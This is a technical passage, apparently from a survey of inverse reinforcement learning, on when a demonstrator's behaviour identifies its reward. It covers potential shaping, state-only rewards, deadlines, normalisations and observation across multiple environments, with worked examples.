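The example of the agent with two rooms, A and B, illustrates the effect of the free numbers. In each room, the agent can stay or switch to the other room, and each action always succeeds. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose the agent picks both actions equally often in each room.

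With $v=(0,0)$, the formula gives $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$ for every action in both states. With $v=(10,0)$, it adds $10-9=1$ to that value for staying in A and 10 for leaving A, adds nothing for staying in B, and subtracts 9 for leaving B.

| Room and action | Reward with $v=(0,0)$ | Reward with $v=(10,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| A, switch | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| B, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
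| B, switch | −0.69 | −9.69 |

The agent in the last column is indifferent between staying and switching, although a reader would probably say that it loves leaving A and hates going back. Leaving A adds 10 once, while staying there forever adds 1 a day, which is also worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. In B, switching subtracts 9 but puts the agent in A the next day, which adds a discounted value of $0.9\times10=9$. These amounts balance only when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

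The values $v=(0,10)$ and $v=(-500,3)$ fit just as well, so knowing exactly how the agent behaves in each room isn't enough to tell which room it prefers.

If we choose $v=0$, the reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and every state has value zero, because the entropy bonuses cancel the rewards on average. Every soft-optimal demonstrator, however far ahead it plans, therefore behaves exactly like one that cares only about the current step. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator, including guided cost learning, which assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. They show that a version of guided cost learning with time-dependent rewards would, given enough data, return $Q-V$, the advantage of each action over the value of the state. This is enough to reproduce the demonstrator's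 choices, but it mixes the immediate reward with the value of later states.

They also ran the inverse problem on a computer, with 10 states, 5 actions and $\gamma=0.95$. They drew the true reward and the transition probabilities at random and gave the learning algorithm the exact policy, so there was no sampling error. From six random starting points, the algorithm found rewards whose policies matched the true one almost perfectly, with errors on the order of one part in ten thousand in the case they plot, but the rewards themselves were wrong. By the count above, the policy left 10 of the reward's 50 degrees of freedom undetermined, so the reward the algorithm found depended on where it started.

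### Rewards that depend on the next state

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state too, which allows successor redistribution. Suppose the river path is dry on nine days out of ten and flooded on the tenth. A cyclist who gets a reward of 1 for taking it either way has the same expected reward as one who gets 2 when it is dry and −8 when it is flooded, because $0.9\times2-0.1\times8=1$. If neither knows whether the path is flooded before choosing, they take it equally often.

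They prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. A Boltzmann-rational policy has the same invariances. In the soft-optimal case, the exponential rule gives the same probabilities for two sets of Q-values if and only if they differ by a constant within each state. Successor redistribution leaves the Q-values unchanged, and potential shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every Q-value in state $s$, so neither affects the policy. Conversely, if two rewards give the same policy, their Q-values differ by some $B(s)$, and shaping one of the rewards with the right potential, $B$ or $-B$, makes the Q-values equal. The remaining difference between the rewards then has an expected value of zero for every state and action, so it is a successor redistribution.

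A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is optimal, so that action's advantage is zero. The advantage of every other action then follows from comparing its frequency with that of the most frequent action.

The reward now has $n^2k$ entries, but the policy still supplies only $n(k-1)$ numbers. For each of the $nk$ state-action pairs, only the average of the $n$ entries for different next states affects the policy, which leaves $n-1$ of them free. Adding the $n$ values of $v$ gives $nk(n-1)+n$ free dimensions. That is 6 out of 8 in the two-room example, and 370 out of 400 with 10 states and 4 actions.

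These counts hold in every environment, but their meaning depends on which transitions can occur. In the two rooms, four of the six free dimensions are rewards for things that never happen, such as staying in A and ending up in B. If each action failed one time in ten, all eight transitions would occur, and the same six dimensions would involve rewards that the agent receives. An observer who cares only about this one environment can avoid the extra freedom by using the average reward for each state and action, as Cao and colleagues do. That average leaves out how the reward depends on the next state, which matters if the chance of a flood changes.

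Limiting the reward to state and action rules out successor redistribution but still leaves $n$ dimensions free. For every $\Phi$, averaging the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ over next states gives a reward change that depends only on state and action and preserves the policy. Skalse and colleagues add that in most environments this limit also rules out some potential shaping, since the unaveraged term usually depends on the next state, but this does not reduce the number of free dimensions.

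### States the demonstrator rarely or never reaches

An observer usually sees trajectories, not the policy itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that for both kinds of noisy demonstrator, the only ambiguity this adds is that rewards can take any value in states that no sequence of actions can reach from the start, such as a locked room with no key.

The village that the optimal cyclist always passed is therefore no longer hidden, at least in theory. A noisy cyclist will eventually take the turning, and the observer can then see how she behaves there. In practice, this could take a long time. If $\beta=1$ and she passes the turning once a day, she takes it about once in 60 years (22,000 passes) when it is worse than riding on by 10, and about once in 1.3 million years when it is worse by 20.

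Among actions that do occur, the rare ones give the least reliable information. When an observer has seen an action $m$ times and $m$ is small compared with the total number of observations, the logarithm of its observed frequency is off by about $1/\sqrt m$. The error is about 0.5 after four sightings and 0.1 after a hundred.

This also softens the contrast with optimal demonstrators. In theory, the fitting set drops from $nk$ dimensions to $n$ as soon as $\lambda$ is above zero. But with $\lambda=0.1$, an action that is worse by 1 is as rare as one that is worse by 10 when $\lambda=1$. So over any realistic period, a demonstrator who hardly ever errs is about as uninformative as one who never errs.

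### Errors that only look like errors

In the economists' model, each option in each period carries a private boost or penalty (a shock) that the observer can't see, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. Kang proves that this model and the soft-optimal one give identical behaviour if $\lambda=1$ and the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with unit scale and an average of zero. This is because, with these shocks, the probability that option $a$ has the highest total is exactly $e^{Q(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of the same term over all options. Both models then have the same value function and the same distribution of trajectories, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

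The ambiguity is also the same. Magnac and Thesmar's theorem leaves the utility of one reference option free in each state, so there are $n$ free numbers, as many as there are values $v(s)$. In Kang's restatement for soft-optimal policies, two rewards lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by averaged potential shaping. Economists usually set the reference option's utility to zero in every state as a normalisation, without inferring from the data that it is zero.

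Magnac and Thesmar needed only a known distribution of shocks, not a Gumbel one, so the $n$ free numbers are not specific to the exponential rule. But the distribution does affect the differences in value that the observer infers. If the cyclist takes the better of two options 73% of the time, the effect is small. Gumbel shocks imply a difference of 1.0, and normally distributed shocks with the same spread imply 1.1. But if she takes the worse option once in a million times, the implied differences are 13.8 and 8.6. The difference inferred from a rare error therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the tails of the shock distribution, which nobody observes.

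### Continuous states and actions

The reward remains ambiguous even when states and actions are continuous, as real positions and speeds are. Cao and colleagues work through an example that goes back to a question Kalman asked in 1964. The state is a point on a line, the action is a push of any strength, and the next state depends linearly on both, with normally distributed noise. The reward is a quadratic function of state and action, which has six coefficients. A soft-optimal demonstrator then draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state and whose variance is constant. The observer learns two numbers for the mean and one for the variance. The other three degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined, and only one of them is an added constant that doesn't affect behavior.

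Without the assumption of a quadratic reward, the demonstrator's behavior constrains the reward much less. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same formula describes all the fitting rewards when the states are continuous and the actions finite in number. A free function of the state replaces the $n$ free numbers, and the only condition on it is that its square has a finite average over the states the demonstrator visits in the long run. They then use a least-squares rule to pick one reward from this infinite-dimensional family, and note that this selects a representative without removing the ambiguity.

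*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also allows continuous actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may change from step to step. Two rewards give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by averaged potential shaping, except on a set of states and actions that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero. This set takes the place of the unreachable states in the finite case.

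They also look at rewards that are weighted sums of a few given features, such as distance and slope, where the observer has to find the weights. Some changes to the weights may leave behaviour the same. Which changes do this doesn't depend on the true weights, so within such a class, either every reward produces the same behaviour as some other reward or none does. Along directions of weight change that affect behaviour, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, but more trajectories don't reduce the error along the other directions.

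## Can assumptions about the form of the reward make it identifiable?

A soft-optimal demonstrator's behavior determines the reward only up to one free number per state, because the observer can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to. If the reward depends only on the state, all the actions available in a state give the same immediate reward. The demonstrator can then prefer one action only because it leads to better states, so its choices are direct evidence of how good those states are.

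In the example with two rooms, an agent that stayed and switched equally often could have preferred either room by any amount. If its reward depends only on the room, this behavior means that the rooms are equally good. If the agent instead stays in A on 73% of days and leaves B on 73% of days, then with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, being in A tomorrow must be worth $1/0.9\approx1.11$ more than being in B. Both rooms offer the same choices, so A's reward must be 1.11 higher than B's.

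### The condition for state-only rewards

Every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy has the form $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$. If the reward depends only on the state, this expression must come to the same number for every action. Cao and colleagues compare each action $a$ with a fixed reference action $a_0$, which gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a_0)\bigr]\,v(s').$$

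They prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some $v$ solves these equations for all states and actions.

If two different functions solve them, their difference $w$ satisfies

$$(P_a-P_{a_0})\,w=0\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

where row $s$ of $P_a$ again holds the probabilities of each next state. In other words, the expected value of $w$ at the next step is the same whatever the demonstrator does. Every constant $w$ has this property. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when no other $w$ has it, or in the language of linear algebra, when only constant vectors lie in the kernel of all the difference matrices. Any other $w$ would change the reward by $w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)w(s')$, which depends on the state but not on the action, so the new reward would also be state-only and fit equally well.

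### Almost every environment meets the condition

The following is an elementary argument, not a published theorem. With $n$ states and at least two actions, stacking the matrices $P_a-P_{a_0}$ vertically gives a matrix $D$ with $n$ columns. $D$ sends constant vectors to zero, so its rank is at most $n-1$. The reward is identifiable exactly when the rank equals $n-1$.

The rank of $D$ is below $n-1$ only if every $(n-1)\times(n-1)$ submatrix has determinant zero. Each of these determinants is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, so if it is nonzero for even one environment, it is zero only on a set of measure zero. A single environment with rank $n-1$ is therefore enough to show that failure is an edge case.

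One such environment has its states arranged in a circle, with one action that stays put and another that moves to the next state. The condition on $w$ then requires each state to have the same $w$ as the next one, so $w$ must be constant and the rank is $n-1$. Further actions only add equations, so they cannot lower the rank. So if the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the reward depends only on the state, the reward is identifiable up to a constant in almost every environment with two or more actions.

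An experiment in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) is consistent with this. The environment had 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities, and the demonstrator received a reward of 1 for taking any action in one particular state. The paper's algorithm recovered this reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the algorithm returned a version that mixed in the value of later states.

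Large random environments identify the reward only weakly, though. Suppose there are 900 states, and each action's next-state probabilities are drawn uniformly at random from all distributions over those states. Every action then spreads the agent almost evenly across the states. If the values of the states have a standard deviation of 1, the expected next values of two actions typically differ by about $\sqrt{2/900}\approx0.05$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, a demonstrator choosing between them takes the better one about 51% of the time, so an observer needs thousands of visits to a state to tell which action the demonstrator prefers there.

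### Chessboards, clocks and the weather

The exceptions include environments that people use. Suppose there are four states, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and the agent can move from either A state to either B state, and vice versa. Suppose also that $\gamma=0.9$, and that we add 9 to the reward in both A states and subtract 10 in both B states.

An agent in an A state collects an extra 9 now and loses 10 at the next step, which discounting reduces to 9. These cancel, and so does every later pair, so the values of the A states don't change. The value of each B state falls by 10. The agent always chooses between two states of the same type, so these changes don't affect its choices. A reward of 1 in A1 and 0 elsewhere therefore produces the same behaviour as (10, 9, −10, −10), which looks like a strong preference for the A states.

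The same alternation occurs whenever every move leads to a square of the opposite colour on a chessboard pattern. In a sliding puzzle, for example, each move shifts the gap to a neighbouring square, so the gap alternates between light and dark squares. An observer can't tell whether the player likes having the gap on a light square, because the player's choices don't affect how often that happens.

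Changing one action is enough to make the reward identifiable up to a constant. If an action in A1 keeps the agent there instead of taking it to B1, the agent can choose between A1 and B2, and so reveals how it compares an A state with a B state. A robot on a grid already has such an action if it stays in place when it drives into a wall.

Another common exception is a part of the state that the agent can't influence. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this an exogenous variable and proves that it makes the reward unidentifiable. For example, if the state includes the weather, the cyclist would choose the same routes whether she dislikes rain by 1 or by 1,000, because no route makes it stop. The observer can still learn whether rain makes the river path worse than the road, because the cyclist can choose between them.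 A step counter or a clock in the state has the same effect, and engineers often include one.

These exceptions can also be hard to detect from data. The same paper warns that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors. Almost every matrix has the highest possible rank, so an estimated matrix usually will too, even when the true one doesn't. Sampling error alone may therefore make the reward look identifiable to an observer who checks the condition on estimated transition probabilities.

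### Linked states, and a gap in an earlier theorem

For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues restate the condition in terms of which states share a predecessor. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. They call an environment reward-decomposable if all its states are linked to each other. In the four-state example, A1 is linked to A2 and B1 to B2, but no A state is linked to a B state.

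In a deterministic environment, each comparison between two actions requires $w$ to be equal at the two states they lead to. Linked states must therefore have equal $w$, and $w$ must be constant exactly when all states are linked to each other. So the reward is identifiable if and only if the environment is reward-decomposable. Cao and colleagues extend this to random transitions, provided that each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since two actions are enough to identify the reward in almost all environments with random transitions.

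Fu and colleagues had used a similar condition to justify adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm that trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from a learner's. The classifier uses a score of the form $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to be the reward and $h$ accounts for any potential-based shaping. They state that if all states are linked and the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only $g$ that reproduces the optimal policy matches the true reward up to a constant.

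Their definition of a link doesn't mention actions and requires only that one state can reach both others with positive probability. Cao and colleagues object that on some readings this isn't enough. For instance, if the demonstrator has only one action, random transitions may link all the states, but watching the demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward.

The four-state example shows that the gap also matters when there are real choices. Suppose every move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. From A1 the agent can now reach A1, B1 or B2, so all four states are linked. But the chance of staying is the same for both actions, so the agent still never chooses between an A state and a B state. Adding 8.1 to the reward in the A states and subtracting 9.1 in the B states leaves every choice unchanged. Fu and colleagues suggest meeting their condition by adding transitions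 from each state to itself. This works here if staying is an action the agent can choose, but not if the agent stays only when a move fails.

Kang proves Fu and colleagues' result for deterministic transitions, where each action leads to a single next state. With random transitions, the demonstrator's choices depend on the average value of the possible next states, so Kang requires that only constant functions have the same expected value at the next state under every action. This is the same as Cao and colleagues' kernel condition. Random transitions also cause a problem for the algorithm, because its score usually depends on which next state the agent reaches, while the quantity it should match, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, does not.

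Later work often took the condition for granted. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents another algorithm for learning state-only rewards, repeats the definition without actions and describes the condition as "mild". In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang, Zhou and Zhou replace the condition with a different test. They average the transition probabilities over the demonstrator's choices into a single matrix $P$, and state that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when $P$ minus the identity matrix has rank $n-1$. They prove that large random matrices pass this test with high probability.

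The conclusion that random environments usually identify a state-only reward is right, but the test doesn't establish it. An environment passes the test if the demonstrator can eventually get from every state to every other. The four-state example passes, even though its reward is not identifiable. The test averages over actions, which discards the comparisons between them, and these comparisons are the observer's only evidence about the reward.

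### Most behaviour fits no state-only reward

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the policies that give every action positive probability form a set with $n(k-1)$ dimensions. A state-only reward has $n$ entries, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the policy, so state-only rewards can produce a set of policies with at most $n-1$ dimensions. This is less than $n(k-1)$ when there are two or more actions, so almost no policy fits a state-only reward exactly. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the set of policies that fit has at most 9 dimensions, while the full set has 30.

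In the two rooms, if the reward depends only on the state, the agent must stay in A exactly as often as it leaves B, since both actions take it to A. An agent that stays put on 73% of days in each room leaves B on only 27%, so no state-only reward can explain its behavior. It may dislike moving, which is a penalty on an action rather than a state. The cyclist's effort in climbing a hill and a robot's use of fuel are similar penalties.

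Storing the last action in the state lets the reward include a cost of moving, but it brings back the ambiguity that the restriction removed. The two rooms become four states: A after staying, A after switching, and the same for B. From A the agent reaches either "A after staying" or "B after switching", and from B it reaches one of the other two. The four states therefore form two separate linked groups, which leaves two free numbers, as many as before the restriction.

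The narrow fit makes the assumption testable. Any policy with positive probabilities fits some reward on states and actions, so no observation can rule out that model. A state-only reward has only 9 dimensions to fit 30 dimensions of behaviour. An exact fit is therefore strong evidence for the model, since almost no action-dependent reward would produce such a policy. Measured frequencies contain sampling error, however, so they will nearly always miss the set of fitting policies slightly. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing $v$ by least squares, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible. If the mismatch is larger than sampling error can explain, the demonstrator isn't soft-optimal for any state-only reward, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the assumption about the planner or the one about the reward is wrong.

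### Tasks with a known last step

A deadline can make it possible to identify a reward that depends on both state and action. On the last step, the demonstrator's choices depend only on immediate rewards. On earlier steps, they also depend on later rewards. If the reward function stays the same throughout, the observer can compare the choices on the last step with those on earlier steps.

Suppose the agent with two rooms has two days left, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. On the last day it is equally likely to stay or switch in either room, so the two actions have the same reward within each room. On the day before, it stays in A 73% of the time and leaves B just as often. The immediate rewards can't explain this preference, so the agent must expect more reward on the last day in A than in B, and the difference is again 1.11. The observer therefore knows all four rewards up to a constant.

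The earlier alternative reward, which gives 9.31 for leaving A, would now be easy to detect. On the last day the agent doesn't have to return, so it would leave A about 8,000 times as often as it stayed.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when the reward can be identified in deterministic environments. In these environments, the probability of each sequence of states and actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can calculate the difference in total reward between any two sequences with the same start. Each total is the sum of the rewards for the state-action pairs visited, so each sequence gives one linear equation. The observer can solve for the individual rewards, up to a constant, if the sequences are varied enough.

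Kim and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from any state to any other, a long enough deadline identifies the reward if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than one divides the length of every round trip. The reward in the four-state example can't be identified because every round trip has an even length. The starting state and the deadline determine the number of visits to A states, so any bonus for these visits adds the same amount to every sequence. A single state where the agent can stay put makes the environment aperiodic, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let it stand still.

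The reward can also be identifiable when the agent can't stay in the same state. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The agent can return to A in two or three steps, and seven steps are enough to identify the reward. More generally, they prove that if the agent can be in any state just before the final step, the reward is identifiable exactly when different sequences of actions produce $n$ linearly independent patterns of expected, discounted visits to the states. This result also covers random transitions.

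In some random environments, the reward can't be identified whatever the deadline. Kim and colleagues point out that if every action leads to a uniformly random next state, a reward that is 10 higher in one state makes the demonstrator choose every action equally often, just as a constant reward does. They also object to using the constant reward as the standard example of ambiguity, because it has wrongly suggested that no model of this kind is ever identifiable. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, a constant reward can't explain every policy.

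The result depends on two assumptions about the demonstrator. First, the reward must not change over time. If it can change at every step, the potential shaping that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe leaves $n$ free numbers at each step. Second, the observer must know what the final state is worth to the demonstrator. If that value is unknown, adding averaged potential shaping to every step and a matching amount to the final value doesn't change the demonstrator's choices, so the reward again has $n$ free numbers. A mouse may expect to be in the maze again tomorrow, so ending an experiment after 50 moves doesn't mean the mouse plans for only 50 moves.

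### Fixing the reward of one action

The economists' normalisation, which fixes the reward of one reference action in each state (the anchor action), removes all the free numbers. If this reward is zero, the formula for fitting rewards at the anchor action $a_s$ becomes

$$v(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_s)\,v(s')-\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, this equation has exactly one solution, and $v$ then determines the rewards of all the other actions. The method works in every environment, including those where assuming a state-only reward does not make the reward identifiable.

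Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit what behaviour the model can fit. For the same reason, we can't tell from behaviour whether the chosen value is right. For the agent with no deadline that picks evenly in both rooms, an economist who sets the reward for staying to 0 in both rooms finds that the reward for switching is also 0. A colleague who sets the reward for staying to 1 in A and 0 in B finds that the reward is 10 for leaving A and −9 for leaving B. Both sets of rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly.

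*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the method by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, while equal weights and an average of zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero. The observer can convert one normalised reward into another without solving the problem again. The choice of normalisation doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the environment where the observer collected the data, but it can affect predictions when the transition probabilities change.

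### Preferring simple rewards

When the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is much larger. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study a grid with 25 cells over 50 steps, where a soft-optimal policy leaves $25\times50=1{,}250$ free parameters in the reward. Among the rewards that fit the policy, they look for a simple one.

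Their first rule is to choose the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending the current interval for as long as a single reward can explain the policy throughout it, then starts a new interval with a new reward. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of changes, and does so in polynomial time.

In the test, the true reward changed five times, at random moments. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times for each of ten random rewards. With estimated policies, it needed 8 million demonstrations to do the same. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million demonstrations and 1.1 with 200,000. The algorithm allows for sampling error, so with less data, a reward with fewer changes can still fit the demonstrations.

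The second rule assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few unknown features, such as being at home or at water, and selects a reward that uses as few features as possible. This means minimising the rank of a matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step, which is hard to do exactly. Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that can be computed efficiently. In their test, the method recovered the two features well, but only after they had aligned its answer with the true features. Any two independent mixtures of "home" and "water" describe the same rewards, so the rule can't identify the two features a person would name.

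### Which assumptions can behaviour contradict?

Counting dimensions shows which assumptions rule out some behaviour and which only select among rewards that explain the same behaviour. The counts in the table are for 10 states and 4 actions, with 20 steps where there is a deadline.

| Assumption | Dimensions of possible behaviour | Dimensions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends only on the state | 30 | At most 9 |
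| The reward stays the same until a known end | 600 | At most 39 |
| One action per state has a fixed reward | 30 | 30 |
| The reward changes as rarely as possible | 600 | 600 |

The first two assumptions are claims about the demonstrator that enough data could contradict. The anchor is a convention when an economist sets it to zero for convenience. It becomes a factual claim if the observer says that the demonstrator gets the same reward from that action in every state. For example, a model of retirement might set the reward for not working to zero for both healthy and sick people. This is harmless as a convention, but as a factual claim it means that people who don't work are equally happy whether they are healthy or sick.

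A preference for simple rewards is also a convention when it is used only to choose one answer. It becomes a factual premise if the observer knows from another source that the demonstrator's aims rarely change, though a reward with the fewest possible changes may still change less often than the true one. A limit set in advance, such as at most five changes in 50 steps, would be a claim that the demonstrator's behaviour could contradict.

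Data other than the demonstrator's choices can replace an assumed normalisation with a measured value. In John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacement, and its reward reflects the cost of a new engine, which an observer can look up. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using medical records in a similar way. If a second dataset gives the average outcome for patients in each state under the same treatment policy, and these outcomes measure the reward, the dataset supplies the one number per state that the choices don't determine.

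## Can watching the same demonstrator in several environments identify the reward?

When the river floods, the cyclist has to choose between the road and the tram, and her choice shows which she prefers. A flood changes the environment but not her reward, so it can reveal preferences that can't be seen in her usual rides. Amin and Singh study experiments of this kind, in which the observer picks an environment, sees the demonstrator's optimal policy in it, and then picks the next one.

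They call ambiguity representational if watching the demonstrator in other environments could never remove it. This covers the two causes they regard as superficial, which are the constant reward and changes that only add a constant to the reward or rescale it. For state-only rewards, they prove that any other difference between rewards is experimental, meaning that some environment would expose it.

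### Binary search with an optimal demonstrator

Suppose there are $d$ states and the observer can choose any transition probabilities. Amin and Singh's algorithm first looks for the state with the highest reward. It groups the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays, the reward of its current state is at least as high as that of the other. One environment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so finding the best state takes about $\log_2 d$ environments. Finding the worst state takes about as many again.

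The algorithm then compares every other state with these two. In each state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If the worst state's reward is 0 and the best state's is 1, taking the gamble shows that the current state's reward is at most $1-\alpha$, and staying shows that it is at least $1-\alpha$. Each new environment halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once.

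In total, it takes $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$ environments to keep the error in every state to at most $\varepsilon$. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, that is about 20 environments: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 6 for the gambles. This is not far from the minimum. With two actions, each policy provides at most 100 bits, and recording 98 rewards to within 0.01 takes about 553 bits, so any method needs at least 6 environments.

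The same count shows that an optimal demonstrator almost never reveals the reward exactly. A finite number of environments provides only finitely many bits, and for almost every reward, small enough changes leave the optimal behaviour the same in every environment. The rewards consistent with that behaviour therefore fill a solid region. The observer can make this region as small as desired, but experimental ambiguity remains generic after any finite number of experiments.

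### Choosing mazes

Because real experimenters usually can't choose arbitrary transition probabilities, Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only build walls in a 10×10 grid. One random cell had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had 0. The observer saw the agent's complete policy in each maze. Amin and Singh measured the error as the largest mistake in any cell's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

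With a single maze, the error was above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Their adaptive method chooses the maze that would rule out the largest volume of rewards in the worst case. After 25 mazes, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The adaptive method had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the smaller rewards, so the random mazes still didn't reliably distinguish cells with a reward of 1 from cells with none. The error with random mazes had also almost stopped falling, perhaps because new mazes of the same kind provided the same information as earlier ones.

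### Two environments with a soft-optimal demonstrator

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals much more per environment. In a single environment, its policy leaves one free number per state, and a rival reward differs from the true one by $w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)w(s')$ for some function $w$. If the observer also sees the demonstrator in a second environment, the same difference must have this form there too:

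$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\,w_1(s')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,w_2(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if these equations force $w_1$ or $w_2$ to be constant. If one is constant, so is the other, and the rival differs from the true reward only by a constant. They prove that in value-distinguishing environments, either no reward fits both policies or the observer can identify the reward up to a constant.

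The two-room agent's even choices between staying and switching fitted both a reward that is the same for every action and a second reward that adds 10 for leaving A and 1 for staying there, and subtracts 9 for leaving B. Now suppose the door sticks, so every attempt to switch fails half the time. An agent with the first reward still chooses evenly. An agent with the second reward tries to leave on 69% of its days in A and 31% of its days in B, because it collects the 10 for each attempt to leave A and can try again the next day if the attempt fails. Adding this second environment rules out every rival except those that add a constant, because the equations for staying give $w_1=w_2$, and the equations for switching then make $w$ equal in the two rooms.

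*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the condition into one that a computer can check. With $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ for the transition matrices of action $a$ in the two environments, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1 .$$

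The matrix has $2n$ columns, and the missing 1 accounts for the added constant. If the two environments differ only in their discount factors, the condition reduces to the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single environment, so changing the discount factor does not help identify the reward in a sliding puzzle.

The paper's experiments agree with the theorem. With 18 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities, the rank was 35, the required value, in all 100 trials. In a grid of 100 cells, observing the demonstrator under two different amounts of random slipping was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant.

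### Almost every pair is enough

An elementary argument, which is not a published theorem, explains the results of these trials. As with state-only rewards, the rank falls short only if certain polynomials in the transition probabilities are all zero, so a single pair of environments that meets the condition shows that failure has measure zero.

The example of two rooms with a sticking door extends to such a pair for any number of states. The states form a circle, with one action that stays put and another that moves to the next state. In the second environment, the move fails half the time. The equations for staying again give $w_1=w_2$, and the equations for moving make $w$ equal in neighbouring states, so $w$ is constant. The argument needs only two actions, and it still holds with more because extra actions only add equations.

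For a soft-optimal demonstrator whose reward depends on state and action, observing only one environment always leaves the reward ambiguous beyond a constant if there are two or more states. Adding a second environment makes such ambiguity an edge case.

But the pairs of environments people build often share the structure that causes the exceptions. In two sliding puzzles with different obstacles, for example, the gap still alternates between light and dark squares. Variables that the demonstrator can't influence, such as the weather, cause the same problem however many environments the observer uses.

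*Identifiability and generalizability* tested two cases of this kind. The first was a model of a firm's investments, in which the firm can't influence shocks to its productivity. With two environments, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The same two environments identified the reward exactly when the observer knew it was a weighted sum of three given features, such as sales and investment. The second case was a grid with random wind. Four demonstrators, each facing a different mix of wind directions, did not identify the reward, and a fifth would have added no information about it. The learned reward still led to an optimal policy under a new mix of winds.

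### The reward has to stay the same

All these results assume that the demonstrator has the same reward in every environment. Economists rely on the same assumption when they predict the effects of a new law. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used data from Denmark, which has one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, to estimate what drivers want from their cars and predict what they would do if the tax were lower. The prediction works only if the tax affects what drivers can afford but not what they want.

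If the reward could differ freely between environments, the second policy would only be evidence about a second reward. The assumption that the reward is shared can at least be tested. With 10 states and 4 actions, two policies provide 60 independent numbers, but a shared reward has only 39 that affect behaviour, so most pairs of policies fit no shared reward. With two actions the test is much weaker, because the policies provide 20 numbers and a shared reward has 19 that affect behaviour. A mismatch may also mean that the demonstrator isn't soft-optimal, which can't be detected from a single environment.

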